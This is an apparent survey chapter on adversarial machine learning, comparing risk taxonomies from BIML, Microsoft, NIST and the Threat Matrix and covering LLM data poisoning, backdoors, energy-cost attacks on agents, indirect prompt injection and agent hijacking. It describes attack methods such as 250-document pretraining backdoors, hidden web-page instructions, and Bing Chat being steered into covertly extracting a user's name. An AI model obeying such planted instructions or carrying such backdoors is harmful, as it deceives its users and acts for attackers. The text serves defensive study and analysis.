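Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models, generally about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

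The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. To control 0.1% of the largest model's training text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

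The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it would obey harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

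These results are consistent with Kearns and Li's bound, which concerns the fraction of corrupt data needed to raise a learner's overall error rate. A backdoor causes errors only on inputs with the trigger, which are so rare in normal use that the overall error rate hardly changes. Clean data also contain almost no examples of the trigger, so adding more clean data does little to counteract the poisoned documents.

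A taxonomy or security test that measures the attacker's power only as a percentage of the training data can therefore be misleading. By that measure, an attacker with 250 documents is over 20 times weaker against the largest model than against the smallest, although the attack worked on both. For backdoors, a threat model should also include the number of poisoned examples and whether the trigger occurs in clean data. The percentage remains useful for attacks in which clean examples directly compete with poisoned ones, such as those that shift an anomaly detector's average.

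Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours. More complex ones, such as making an AI agent take harmful actions in particular circumstances, may need more examples. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch. They also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted this early would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

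## Risk analysis of whole machine learning systems

A developer's choices about how to collect and filter text partly determine whether poisoned documents end up in a language model's training data. Most earlier taxonomies start from the training data or the finished model and leave out these choices. In 2019 and 2020, several organisations tried to cover the whole system around a model, and some included mistakes that engineers make without any attack.

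McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) drew up the longest list of risks in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, written for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). They thought machine learning was repeating the early history of software security, when companies fixed bugs one at a time as hackers found them. They proposed looking for weaknesses while designing a system instead.

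### Nine components and 78 risks

The analysis divides a generic system into nine components and lists risks for each. The spam filter in this table is an added illustration:

| Component | In a spam filter | Risks | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | All the mail the filter could learn from | 13 | The source is open to tampering |
| Dataset assembly | Turning mail into labelled features | 8 | The conversion loses information |
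| Datasets | Training, validation and test sets | 7 | An attacker poisons the training set |
| Learning algorithm | The method for calculating weights | 11 | A filter that keeps learning drifts off course |
| Evaluation | Counting errors on test mail | 7 | The test set is too much like the training set |
| Inputs | New mail | 5 | Adversarial examples |
| Model | The learned weights | 5 | A downloaded model contains a trojan |
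| Inference algorithm | The program that scores new mail | 6 | Confidence scores help attackers improve their inputs |
| Outputs | Labels and scores | 7 | An attacker changes a label on its way to the user |

Like the eight attack points in biometrics, the components show where something can go wrong, but they also include training. Another ten risks concern the system as a whole. For example, if a detector raises too many false alarms, its users may start to ignore it. There are 79 entries in all, but McGraw and colleagues count 78, probably because two entries share a number.

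The number of risks listed for a component is a poor guide to its importance. McGraw and colleagues consider the learning algorithm much less of a security risk than the data, yet they list more risks for it than for any other component except raw data.

### Design flaws and attacks

From the full list, McGraw and colleagues chose the ten risks they considered most important:

1. Adversarial examples
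2. Data poisoning
3. Online system manipulation, in which an attacker gradually retrains a system that learns during use
4. Transfer learning attacks, which exploit a pre-trained model that other developers build on
5. Data confidentiality, because a model may reveal what it learned from sensitive records
6. Data trustworthiness, meaning whether the sources are suitable and reliable
7. Reproducibility, because nobody can check results that nobody can repeat
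8. Overfitting
9. Encoding integrity, meaning whether the processing of the data introduces a bias
10. Output integrity, because an attacker may alter the results before they reach the user

Some of these risks come from attackers and others from design flaws, which McGraw and colleagues define as the result of mistakes by well-meaning engineers. Overfitting, for example, can occur without an attacker, but it makes membership inference easier. They define an attack as a coordinated use of one or more risks to compromise a system. Fixing a flaw can therefore prevent several attacks, including some that nobody has tried.

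They classified the attacks separately, by what the attacker does and which part of the system it affects:

| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Poisoning | Adversarial examples | Publishing a model with a backdoor |
| Extraction | Membership and property inference | Working out a secret input from a known output | Copying the model |

This grid classifies the warfarin attack as input extraction, a more accurate label than the *SoK* survey's "training data extraction". The grid also separates two effects that a single message can have on a filter that retrains on incoming mail: changing how the filter treats that message (input manipulation) and changing how it treats later ones (data manipulation). The grid has no category for attacks that only slow a system down, but denial of service is listed among the ten system-wide risks.

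### The risks of assembling a dataset

Dataset assembly shows how closely flaws and attacks are related. It has eight risks:

| Risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Encoding integrity | Converting text to a simpler character set removes the accents from Spanish words |
| Annotation | An attacker interferes with the labelling, or the examples are too specific to generalise from |
| Normalisation | Standardising the data removes the feature that matters or makes the task unrealistically easy |
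| Partitioning | Engineers divide the data badly into training, validation and test sets |
| Fusion | The algorithm combines data from several sensors in an unexpected way |
| Filtering | An attacker who knows how the system filters raw data uses this to design malicious inputs |
| Adversarial partitions | An attacker influences which examples go into which set |
| Randomness | An attacker can control choices that should be random |

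Partitioning and adversarial partitions are the same weakness, except that the second involves an attacker. Suppose a spam filter catches 99% of ordinary spam but only 20% of fake invoices, which make up a tenth of all spam. In a representative test set of 1,000 spam messages, it would catch 891 of the 900 ordinary ones and 20 of the 100 fake invoices, or 91% overall. If the test set contains no fake invoices, the measured rate is 99%, and the engineers have no reason to look for the problem. An engineer could leave the fake invoices out through carelessness or dishonesty.

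For this component, McGraw and colleagues suggest only checking the data for anomalies and preparing for faulty sensors. Comparing the three datasets mathematically would be more useful against the fake invoices, but they list that remedy under the next component. An engineer therefore has to read beyond the entry for a problem to find what might prevent it.

### Three other schemes

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional ones, such as incomplete testing. It also records whether each attack breaks the usual technical rules of access. Seven of the eleven, including poisoning and model stealing, do not, so passwords and permissions offer little protection against them.

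Kumar and colleagues tried out the scheme with teams at Microsoft and 23 outside partners. Developers and lawyers often equated these failures with familiar attacks such as data theft, so the final version explains the differences. Microsoft also changed its development process so that engineers check for these threats before a system goes into use.

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns et al., 2019), a draft report for NIST, had a narrower scope. It left out design flaws and biased data on the grounds that these are not attacks. The report combined more than a dozen earlier surveys into a taxonomy with branches for attacks, defences and consequences. Most earlier schemes treated consequences as part of the attacker's goal. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may differ from what the attacker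 wanted.

The draft counts unacceptably slow answers as an availability violation, which would include sponge examples. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the draft concentrated on supervised learning and classification, and they asked for a broader perspective. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first draft of its current guide.

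The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix follows the steps of an intrusion. Microsoft and MITRE released it in October 2020 with contributions from eleven other organisations. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used to break into computer networks, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new format. Each column is a tactic, such as reconnaissance or evasion, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that tactic. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) explains that real attackers combine attacks on models with ordinary methods such as phishing. It also reports that attackers usually steal a model to evade it later.

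One of the Matrix's examples, in its *Case Studies Page*, concerns a commercial email filter made by Proofpoint. Two researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, built a copy of the filter from the scores it gave to emails. They used an algorithm to find out what the copy scored favourably, then wrote malicious emails that got past the real filter. The table shows where each scheme would put this attack, and where it would put an invented accident in which engineers test a filter only on English mail and it then fails on Spanish mail:

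| Scheme | Copying and evading the filter | Testing only on English mail |
|---|---|---|
| BIML | Model extraction, then input manipulation; revealing the scores is a risk in itself | Unrepresentative test data |
| Microsoft | Model stealing, then a perturbation attack; neither breaks access rules | Incomplete testing |
| Draft NIST report | Extraction, then evasion, with violations of confidentiality and integrity | Outside its scope |
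| Threat Matrix | A series of steps ending in evasion | Not an attack technique, so not included |

The Matrix is useful to an analyst who needs to know what an intruder might do next. An engineer designing the filter would learn more from BIML's entry on confidence scores. In it, BIML warns that the scores help attackers but adds that a system is much harder to use correctly without them.

### How ready companies were

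Microsoft had reason to write for security analysts. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including businesses, non-profits and government bodies. All 28 considered AI security important to their work, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst thought attacks on models looked futuristic and was much more worried about phishing and ordinary malware.

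Of the 25 organisations that answered the question, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The paper's introduction and Microsoft's later announcement give the figure as 25 of 28, which seems to include three government bodies that did not give a satisfactory answer. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against these attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to deal with the problem.

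The researchers also asked which attack would harm each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could give only one. They measure concern, which may not match the danger. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users and that Microsoft had to shut down within a day because it posted offensive messages. The sample was also small, mostly American and European, and weighted towards security-sensitive fields, so awareness elsewhere may have been lower still. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Boenisch and colleagues later interviewed 72 participants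 and also found little awareness of these threats.

The interview study called for a shared catalogue of attacks, preferably an extension of ATT&CK. The Threat Matrix provided one eight months later.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Companies' lack of concern might also reflect the attacks they see. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use much simpler methods than those in most of the research.

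"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports no incident involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. It then examines phishing pages from a security company's detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

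Real attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam detector had four layers that mixed machine learning with other methods. The first layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. The system delayed its response, so a spammer could not easily tell which message had caused it.

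Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues thought this neglected the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The team in third place used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on specialised algorithms. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human labour.

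Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. Their phishing evidence came from pages that the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely.

Another reply is that attackers may not need gradients to achieve the same result. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that they could make random changes and keep the best ones, much as Xu and colleagues did with PDFs. A gradient attack is then a quick way to estimate what a patient attacker could find. But *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks without gradients on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than papers had reported, because of common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

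The Proofpoint case shows that outsiders can copy and evade a commercial product, but Pearce and Landers were researchers, so the case is not evidence that criminals do the same. Gradient attacks are a poor basis for deciding what a company should fix first, because that decision depends more on what attackers can do with few resources.

### Long lists and the problem of priorities

None of the four schemes measures how likely a risk is or how much harm it would do. McGraw and colleagues chose their top ten risks by judgement and ranked adversarial examples first, although they thought this risk received too much attention compared with others. Tabassi and colleagues gave no figures because they expected risk to depend heavily on how an organisation uses a system. According to its documentation, the Threat Matrix is not meant for setting priorities. Microsoft came closest with a companion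 document that rates types of vulnerability by severity, but these ratings do not show how often attacks occur.

A long list of risks can still be practical if engineers first remove the entries that do not apply to their system. For example, a text-only spam filter has no sensors to combine, and one that never learns during use cannot be gradually retrained. Engineers can then estimate the likelihood and harm of each remaining risk. Both steps take knowledge that most of the organisations in the interview study lacked. The shorter lists are easier to use but omit some risks. The Threat Matrix, for example, has no entry for unrepresentative test data.

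In 2024, BIML adapted its analysis in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models*. According to BIML's *Results* page, the new version describes 81 risks and again selects a top ten. The total hardly changed, but the analysis put much more emphasis on the lack of information about how models work and what they learned from. Two of the 2020 entries dealt with systems that nobody fully understands. Journalist Robert Lemos (2024) reported that BIML now considered a lack of visibility the root cause of more than a quarter of the risks, or at least 21.

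Users of a language model usually know little about how its provider collected and cleaned the training data. Even the provider tends to check the data only superficially, because there is so much of it. The 2020 analysis advised engineers to protect their data sources and track every change to their datasets, but a company that rents access to someone else's language model can't do either for the model's training data.

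## Classical categories in generative-AI frameworks

BIML wrote a separate risk analysis for language models, whereas NIST covers old and new systems in one guide. This makes the guide a good place to check which of the older categories are still in use. It has one taxonomy of attacks for predictive AI, such as spam filters, which classifies or forecasts, and another for generative AI, such as chatbots, which produces text, images or other content. The two kinds overlap because a language model can also classify, so an engineer who uses one to filter spam would have to look in both taxonomies.

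### Two finished editions and a draft

The first finished edition is dated 2023, but NIST published it in January 2024. It already covered both predictive and generative AI. In the second edition, published in March 2025, NIST restructured the material on generative AI and added a numbered index of attacks. Staff from the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes joined as authors. NIST also dropped "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" from the keywords and added "abuse".

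The two taxonomies of 2025 describe attackers in similar terms:

| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Violating availability, integrity or privacy | The same three, plus misuse |
| Stages | Training and deployment | The same, with training split into pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Capabilities | Controlling training data, test data, the model or its source code; sending queries | Controlling training data, the model or outside resources; sending queries |
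| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | The same |

The main difference in attacker capabilities is that control of outside resources replaces control of test data. A spammer writes the whole message that a spam filter receives. But a chatbot's input may combine a user's question, the developer's instructions and a web page written by someone else, so an attacker may control only the web page.

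The index has 15 numbered attacks for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI. Only five appear in both: data poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and membership inference. This count understates how much carried over, because the index is incomplete. For example, NIST says model extraction applies to both kinds of AI, but the index doesn't list it under generative AI. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the page where the index begins.

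On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor for comment until 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest finished one. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on AI agents, and the draft has a separate index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Apart from that change and the publication series name, the abstract is the same as in 2025, and its list of dimensions includes the stage of attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

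### What became of eight attacks

This table compares each attack's early classification with its place in the 2025 edition:

| Attack | Early classification | Predictive AI | Generative AI | Change in definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Exploratory integrity (Berkeley, 2006) | Integrity | No entry of its own | Includes misbehaviour other than a wrong label |
| Availability poisoning | Causative availability (Berkeley, 2006) | Availability | Availability | Covers errors of both kinds, as in 2006 but not 2010 |
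| Targeted poisoning | Causative, targeted (Berkeley, 2006) | Integrity | Integrity | Includes blocking a chosen harmless input |
| Backdoors | Integrity poisoning (*Wild Patterns*, 2018) | Integrity | Integrity and privacy | Includes tampering with the model or its code |
| Membership inference | Membership (*SoK*, 2016) | Privacy | Privacy | Almost none |
| Data extraction | Training data extraction (*SoK*, 2016) | Privacy, as "reconstruction" | Privacy | Includes data that the model receives only in use |
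| Model extraction | Confidentiality (*SoK*, 2016) | Privacy | Privacy, but not in the index | Includes partial details, such as the size of a layer |
| Resource exhaustion | Exploratory availability (Berkeley, 2010) | Availability, as "energy-latency" | Availability, as "increased computation" | Requires no errors |

Evasion is the only one of the eight classical categories whose name largely disappeared from the generative taxonomy. NIST's announcement of the guide listed evasion among attacks on generative AI, but the guide itself lists poisoning and two kinds of attack through prompts, the text that a language model receives.

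Evasion methods carried over to generative AI more than the term "evasion" did. NIST describes attackers who use gradients to find text that makes a chatbot answer forbidden requests. Text found this way on a model with public weights can also work on models that attackers can only query, much as adversarial images transfer between classifiers. A chatbot has no "legitimate" label to aim for, so attackers optimise for something else, such as a reply that begins as if the model had agreed.

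The guide's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which is broad enough to cover chatbots, but its discussion of evasion concentrates on small changes to images. The real cases in the guide are much less subtle. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in order to claim unemployment benefits, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. A man in New Jersey later got past the service's face recognition with wigs.

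Papernot and colleagues had separated the confidentiality of a model from the privacy of its training data, but NIST calls both "privacy" on the grounds that researchers tend to do so. For generative AI, the privacy category also includes documents that a model looks up and the developer's hidden instructions. An attacker who steals these may learn nothing about the training data. Membership inference stayed the same, but in the generative part of NIST's guide it is mainly a step in extracting data.

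NIST's taxonomy also covers Huang and colleagues' causative privacy attack, in which an attacker corrupts training to reveal other people's data. *Wild Patterns* had left the cell for this attack empty in its table. For generative AI, NIST lists backdoor poisoning under privacy and describes an attack that uses fine-tuning to extract personal information from a model's earlier training data. For predictive AI, it reports that poisoning can make property inference more effective.

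### Poisoning after training became several stages

NIST defines poisoning as interfering with a model during training, through the data or the training process. This includes a dishonest supplier altering a model's weights, which the Berkeley definition of "causative" attacks excluded.

For a spam filter, training was one procedure that the owner repeated on new mail. A language model goes through several, each with its own data:

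| Stage | Training data | Example of poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Huge amounts of text, mostly from the web | Buying web domains that a dataset links to and replacing their pages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A small set of good answers | Making the model give useless answers when a phrase appears |
| Learning from human feedback | People's comparisons of answers | Planting a word that unlocks forbidden answers |

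Different organisations may carry out these stages, and a company that adapts a finished model inherits the effects of any earlier attack. Defences also differ by stage. The publisher of a dataset can provide a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so developers can detect pages replaced after publication. Hashes don't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher recorded it, or if the poison is in people's ratings.

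Three other attacks are borderline cases under the definition. In "knowledge base poisoning", an attacker plants a false document in a collection that a model searches when it answers questions. This is not poisoning by NIST's definition because it does not alter the model's training, and the guide discusses it under prompt injection. Deleting the document ends the attack, whereas a model trained on a poisoned document may need retraining.

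In "fine-tuning circumvention", someone trains a model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This changes the training, but the attacker is the one doing it, so the guide treats it as misuse.

The third attack exploits quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. An attacker can release a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when a user quantises it. This resembles a backdoor, but the trigger is a routine step in preparing the model rather than part of an input.

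The real poisoning incidents in the guide are closer to the older attacks. They include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, and a case in which someone submitted variants of a piece of ransomware to mislead the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In all three, the system kept learning after its release, and attackers exploited the updates. The guide gives no comparable incident in which an attacker poisoned a large language model's pre-training data, although researchers have shown that such attacks are possible.

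### Availability: errors, delays and costs

Sponge examples are inputs that make a neural network use extra time and energy. In 2020, they provided a clear example of exploratory availability attacks, a category that had been nearly empty. NIST calls these energy-latency attacks and notes that the attacker needs only query access.

Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an attacker can increase energy use by finding images that produce few zeros inside the network. A language model does a similar amount of work for every token it reads or writes, so strange spellings that split into many tokens take longer to process, as do questions that draw long answers.

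Agents, which call a language model repeatedly, can multiply the cost. After each step, the program adds the result to the text that the model receives next. If the original instructions have c tokens and each step adds t more, then over n steps the model reads:

tokens read = n × c + t × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose c is 2,000 and t is 1,000. The model reads 20,000 tokens in a task that takes 5 steps. If an attacker tricks the agent into taking 50 steps, the model reads 1,325,000 tokens, about 66 times as many. Reusing earlier calculations reduces the computation, and limiting the number of steps can stop the attack, although a low limit would also interrupt long legitimate tasks.

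An attacker may need only a sentence to make a language model start a long computation. NIST describes hidden instructions in a document that tell a model to carry out a slow task before answering, and notes that these instructions can be short. By contrast, a spammer who wanted to overload a text filter had to send a lot of mail, because the filter did little work for each message.

NIST defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system. The delays fit this definition well. Runaway costs fit it only if they eventually affect users, because an agent's owner can receive an enormous bill while every customer still gets a prompt answer.

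Other attacks in the category cause no delay. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to stop a chatbot from using its search function while the rest keeps working. Such an instruction can also make the model replace letters with lookalikes, so that a person can read the output but the next program cannot process it. The category therefore now includes attacks that cause too many errors, slow responses or the loss of one function. These effects need different measurements, since an accuracy test would not detect slow responses and a speed test would not detect a disabled search function.

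### Integrity without false negatives

In the Berkeley taxonomy of 2010, an integrity violation let harmful inputs through as false negatives. NIST defines an integrity violation as making a system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. That result can be a false positive, such as a competitor's bid being sent to the spam folder, so the type of error no longer distinguishes integrity violations from availability violations.

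For poisoning, the guide separates them mainly by how many inputs the attack affects. Availability poisoning typically damages a model's performance on everything, while targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a few chosen inputs. Two of the four ways to poison a spam filter therefore change category:

| Effect on the filter | Berkeley, 2010 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes one chosen spam message | Integrity | Integrity |
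| Passes most spam | Integrity | Availability |
| Blocks one chosen legitimate message | Availability | Integrity |
| Blocks most legitimate mail | Availability | Availability |

The change also affects how the guide classifies older research. NIST calls Perdisci and colleagues' fake-worm attack on Polygraph an availability attack because it ruined the signatures in general. Under the 2010 definition, the attack violated integrity whenever it let the worm through. The guide also lists an attack on detectors that protect industrial equipment under availability. The attacker supplies false sensor readings during training so that the detector misses a later attack, which is a false negative.

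Figures for "availability attacks" are comparable only if the researchers used the same definition. An engineer using the Berkeley definition knows which error to measure, while the newer definition works for systems with more than two classes, where "false negative" has no clear meaning.

It also works for systems that have no classes, though measurement is harder. The Berkeley group's cost function, C(x, f(x), y), compares a classifier's answer with the true label, y. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers, so there is no single y. NIST's examples of integrity violations include false summaries, hidden sources and recommendations of fraudulent products. A summary might omit a source because of an attack, an ordinary mistake or a reasonable judgement that the source was unimportant, and readers can't always tell which from the summary.

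One solution is to measure whether the attacker succeeded. AgentDojo, one of the tests the guide lists, puts malicious instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Testers can then check whether the agent carried out the malicious task. This gives a clear result for a planned attack but would miss subtler harm, such as slightly worse advice.

### Ideas that dropped out

The 2025 edition uses "deployment-time" and "training-time" attacks in place of "exploratory" and "causative", which do not appear in it. The new terms are easier to understand, and they avoid the old confusion over whether an exploratory attack means evading a model or stealing information from it. NIST cites *Wild Patterns* and a scheme by Suciu and colleagues as sources for its classification, but not the Berkeley taxonomy, and its references include no paper with Barreno as first author. However, *Wild Patterns*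 built on the Berkeley taxonomy, so two of that taxonomy's three axes reached the guide indirectly.

The third axis, specificity, is no longer a separate dimension, but part of it now helps to distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks. The guide calls an attack "universal" if it works on many different inputs. It uses "targeted" both for poisoning aimed at a few inputs and for evasion aimed at a chosen wrong class, two meanings that *Wild Patterns* had tried to separate.

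NIST's taxonomy drops the attacker's costs almost completely. NIST cites Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek for showing that spammers could fool linear classifiers, but does not use their method of weighing the cost of disguising a message against the gain from getting it through. It mentions the distance between inputs and the number of queries, but neither shows whether an attack is worth the attacker's time. It comes closest to considering costs when it remarks that testing may make attacks too difficult for some attackers. NIST deliberately leaves decisions about risk to others, but the omission makes the taxonomy less useful for deciding which attack to prevent first.

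Other citations are less accurate. NIST traces evasion to Kearns and Li's 1988 work, but their attacker corrupts training examples, which is poisoning by the guide's own definition. The guide also expands RONI, the Berkeley defence that rejects harmful training messages, as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of "reject on negative impact". These errors do not affect the classification, but they make the guide unreliable as a history of the field.

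Problem-space constraints, the conditions a real object must meet, appear in one short passage on evasion in cybersecurity. Giving them less space makes sense for language models, because someone who calculates a sequence of tokens can usually just convert it to text, whereas an attacker who calculates feature values for a PDF may be unable to build a file with those values.

Some of the same constraints nevertheless appear in the generative part of the guide, though not under the same name. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may have to keep readers from noticing them, a constraint that Pierazzi and colleagues called plausibility. The instructions must also still work after a program has cut the page into pieces and selected a few for the model to read, which they called robustness to preprocessing. NIST describes attacks designed to survive this process.

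## Categories that arrived with language models

NIST's generative taxonomy also contains attacks that its predictive one lacks. In prompt injection, text in a language model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Other attacks get a model to do things its developer forbids. Three questions help to tell a new category from a new name for an old one:

1. Did an earlier scheme have a place for the attack?
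2. Do the old roles hold, with an outsider attacking a system and its owner or users suffering the harm?
3. Can testers define the failure as an error against a correct label?

For a spammer who adds harmless words to get past a filter, the answer to all three is yes. The newer attacks give more mixed results:

| Attack | What happens | Earlier place? | Old roles? | Correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
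| Indirect prompt injection | Someone plants instructions in a document that another person's model will read | Partly | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Agent hijacking | Planted instructions make an agent act for the attacker | Only in ordinary software security | Mostly | No, but testers can check what the agent did |
| Jailbreak | A user gets round the limits on a model's output | Yes, if evasion covers any forbidden output | No, the user attacks | Roughly |
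| Misuse | A user gets a model's help with something its developer forbids | No | No, and the victim may be a stranger | No |
| System-prompt extraction | A user gets a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions | Nearly | As in model extraction | Not needed |

### Instructions in someone else's text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens that contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and any documents the program has looked up. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only one of the documents.

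Suppose a user asks a travel assistant which of three guesthouses to book. The owner of one has added a sentence to its web page, in white text on a white background, asking AI programs to recommend it above the others.

| Text the model reads | Author | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend places by price and location | The assistant's developer | Instruction |
| Which of these three should I book? | The user | Instruction |
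| Three descriptions of guesthouses | The three owners | Information |
| The hidden sentence | One of the owners | An instruction among the information |

If the model follows the hidden sentence, the user may pay more for a worse room, and the other owners lose a booking. Spammers were already hiding words in white text in 2004, but those words only changed the score of the message that contained them. The guesthouse owner's sentence also changes how the model treats the other two pages.

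Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, including text invisible to the user. In one test, the page contained a planted instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked friendly questions about the user's work, then offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they were on a web page.

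Greshake and colleagues classified the dangers by result: gathering information, fraud, intrusion, spreading malware, manipulating content and disrupting availability. They hoped this classification would outlast particular techniques. Their demonstrations showed what was possible but did not measure how often the attacks worked.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues described a similar attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). They looked for short sequences of words that produce a chosen output when added to any input. One target was a program that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph of text. They imagined an attacker who edits a web page so that other people's questions get a false answer. For questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where", their triggers produced the attacker's answer almost half the time.

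The roles were the same as in indirect prompt injection, but the program could only copy part of the paragraph, so the trigger had to contain the false answer. A language model can carry out a task that the attacker merely describes. The Berkeley taxonomy would class the guesthouse owner's attack as exploratory and, in a broad sense, as an integrity violation, but it has no way to record that the input has several authors or that only some of them are entitled to give instructions.

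### The comparison with SQL injection

Keeping instructions and data apart is an old problem in software. Many websites send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. NIST compares the flaw behind this attack, called SQL injection, to the one behind prompt injection, since a language model also receives data and instructions through the same channel.

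In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the similarity between the two attacks gives engineers false hope. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by ensuring that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. A language model has no such division between data and commands, because it only predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Developers can mark some text as data or train a model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

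The history of SQL injection also suggests that improvement can be slow. According to David C, the attack was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults.

### Agents as confused deputies

Injected instructions are more dangerous when an agent can send emails or run programs. A hijacked agent can delete its user's files or send them to a stranger, as well as give the user false answers. In one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications, an email assistant read a message containing planted instructions and forwarded the instructions to people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read them.

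David C suggests treating a language model as a "confused deputy", a term from the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, and users could name a file to receive extra output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The user had no permission to change this file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request.

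An email assistant likewise has its owner's authority to send mail and may use it for a stranger's request. Engineers can repair a program like the compiler by making it use only the user's permissions to open files the user names, but a language model mixes all its sources together, so it can't reliably identify whose request it is carrying out. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This would stop the assistant from forwarding private files after it has read a stranger's email, even when its owner has a good reason to want them forwarded.

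The machine learning schemes before 2020 had no category for hijacking because the classifiers they covered mostly returned labels and scores. Other programs acted on those results, as when an intrusion detector blocked an innocent machine, but the attacker could not choose a completely different action. NIST's 2025 guide mentions hijacking under integrity and includes a short section on the security of agents, but its index has no separate number for hijacking.

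### Jailbreaks

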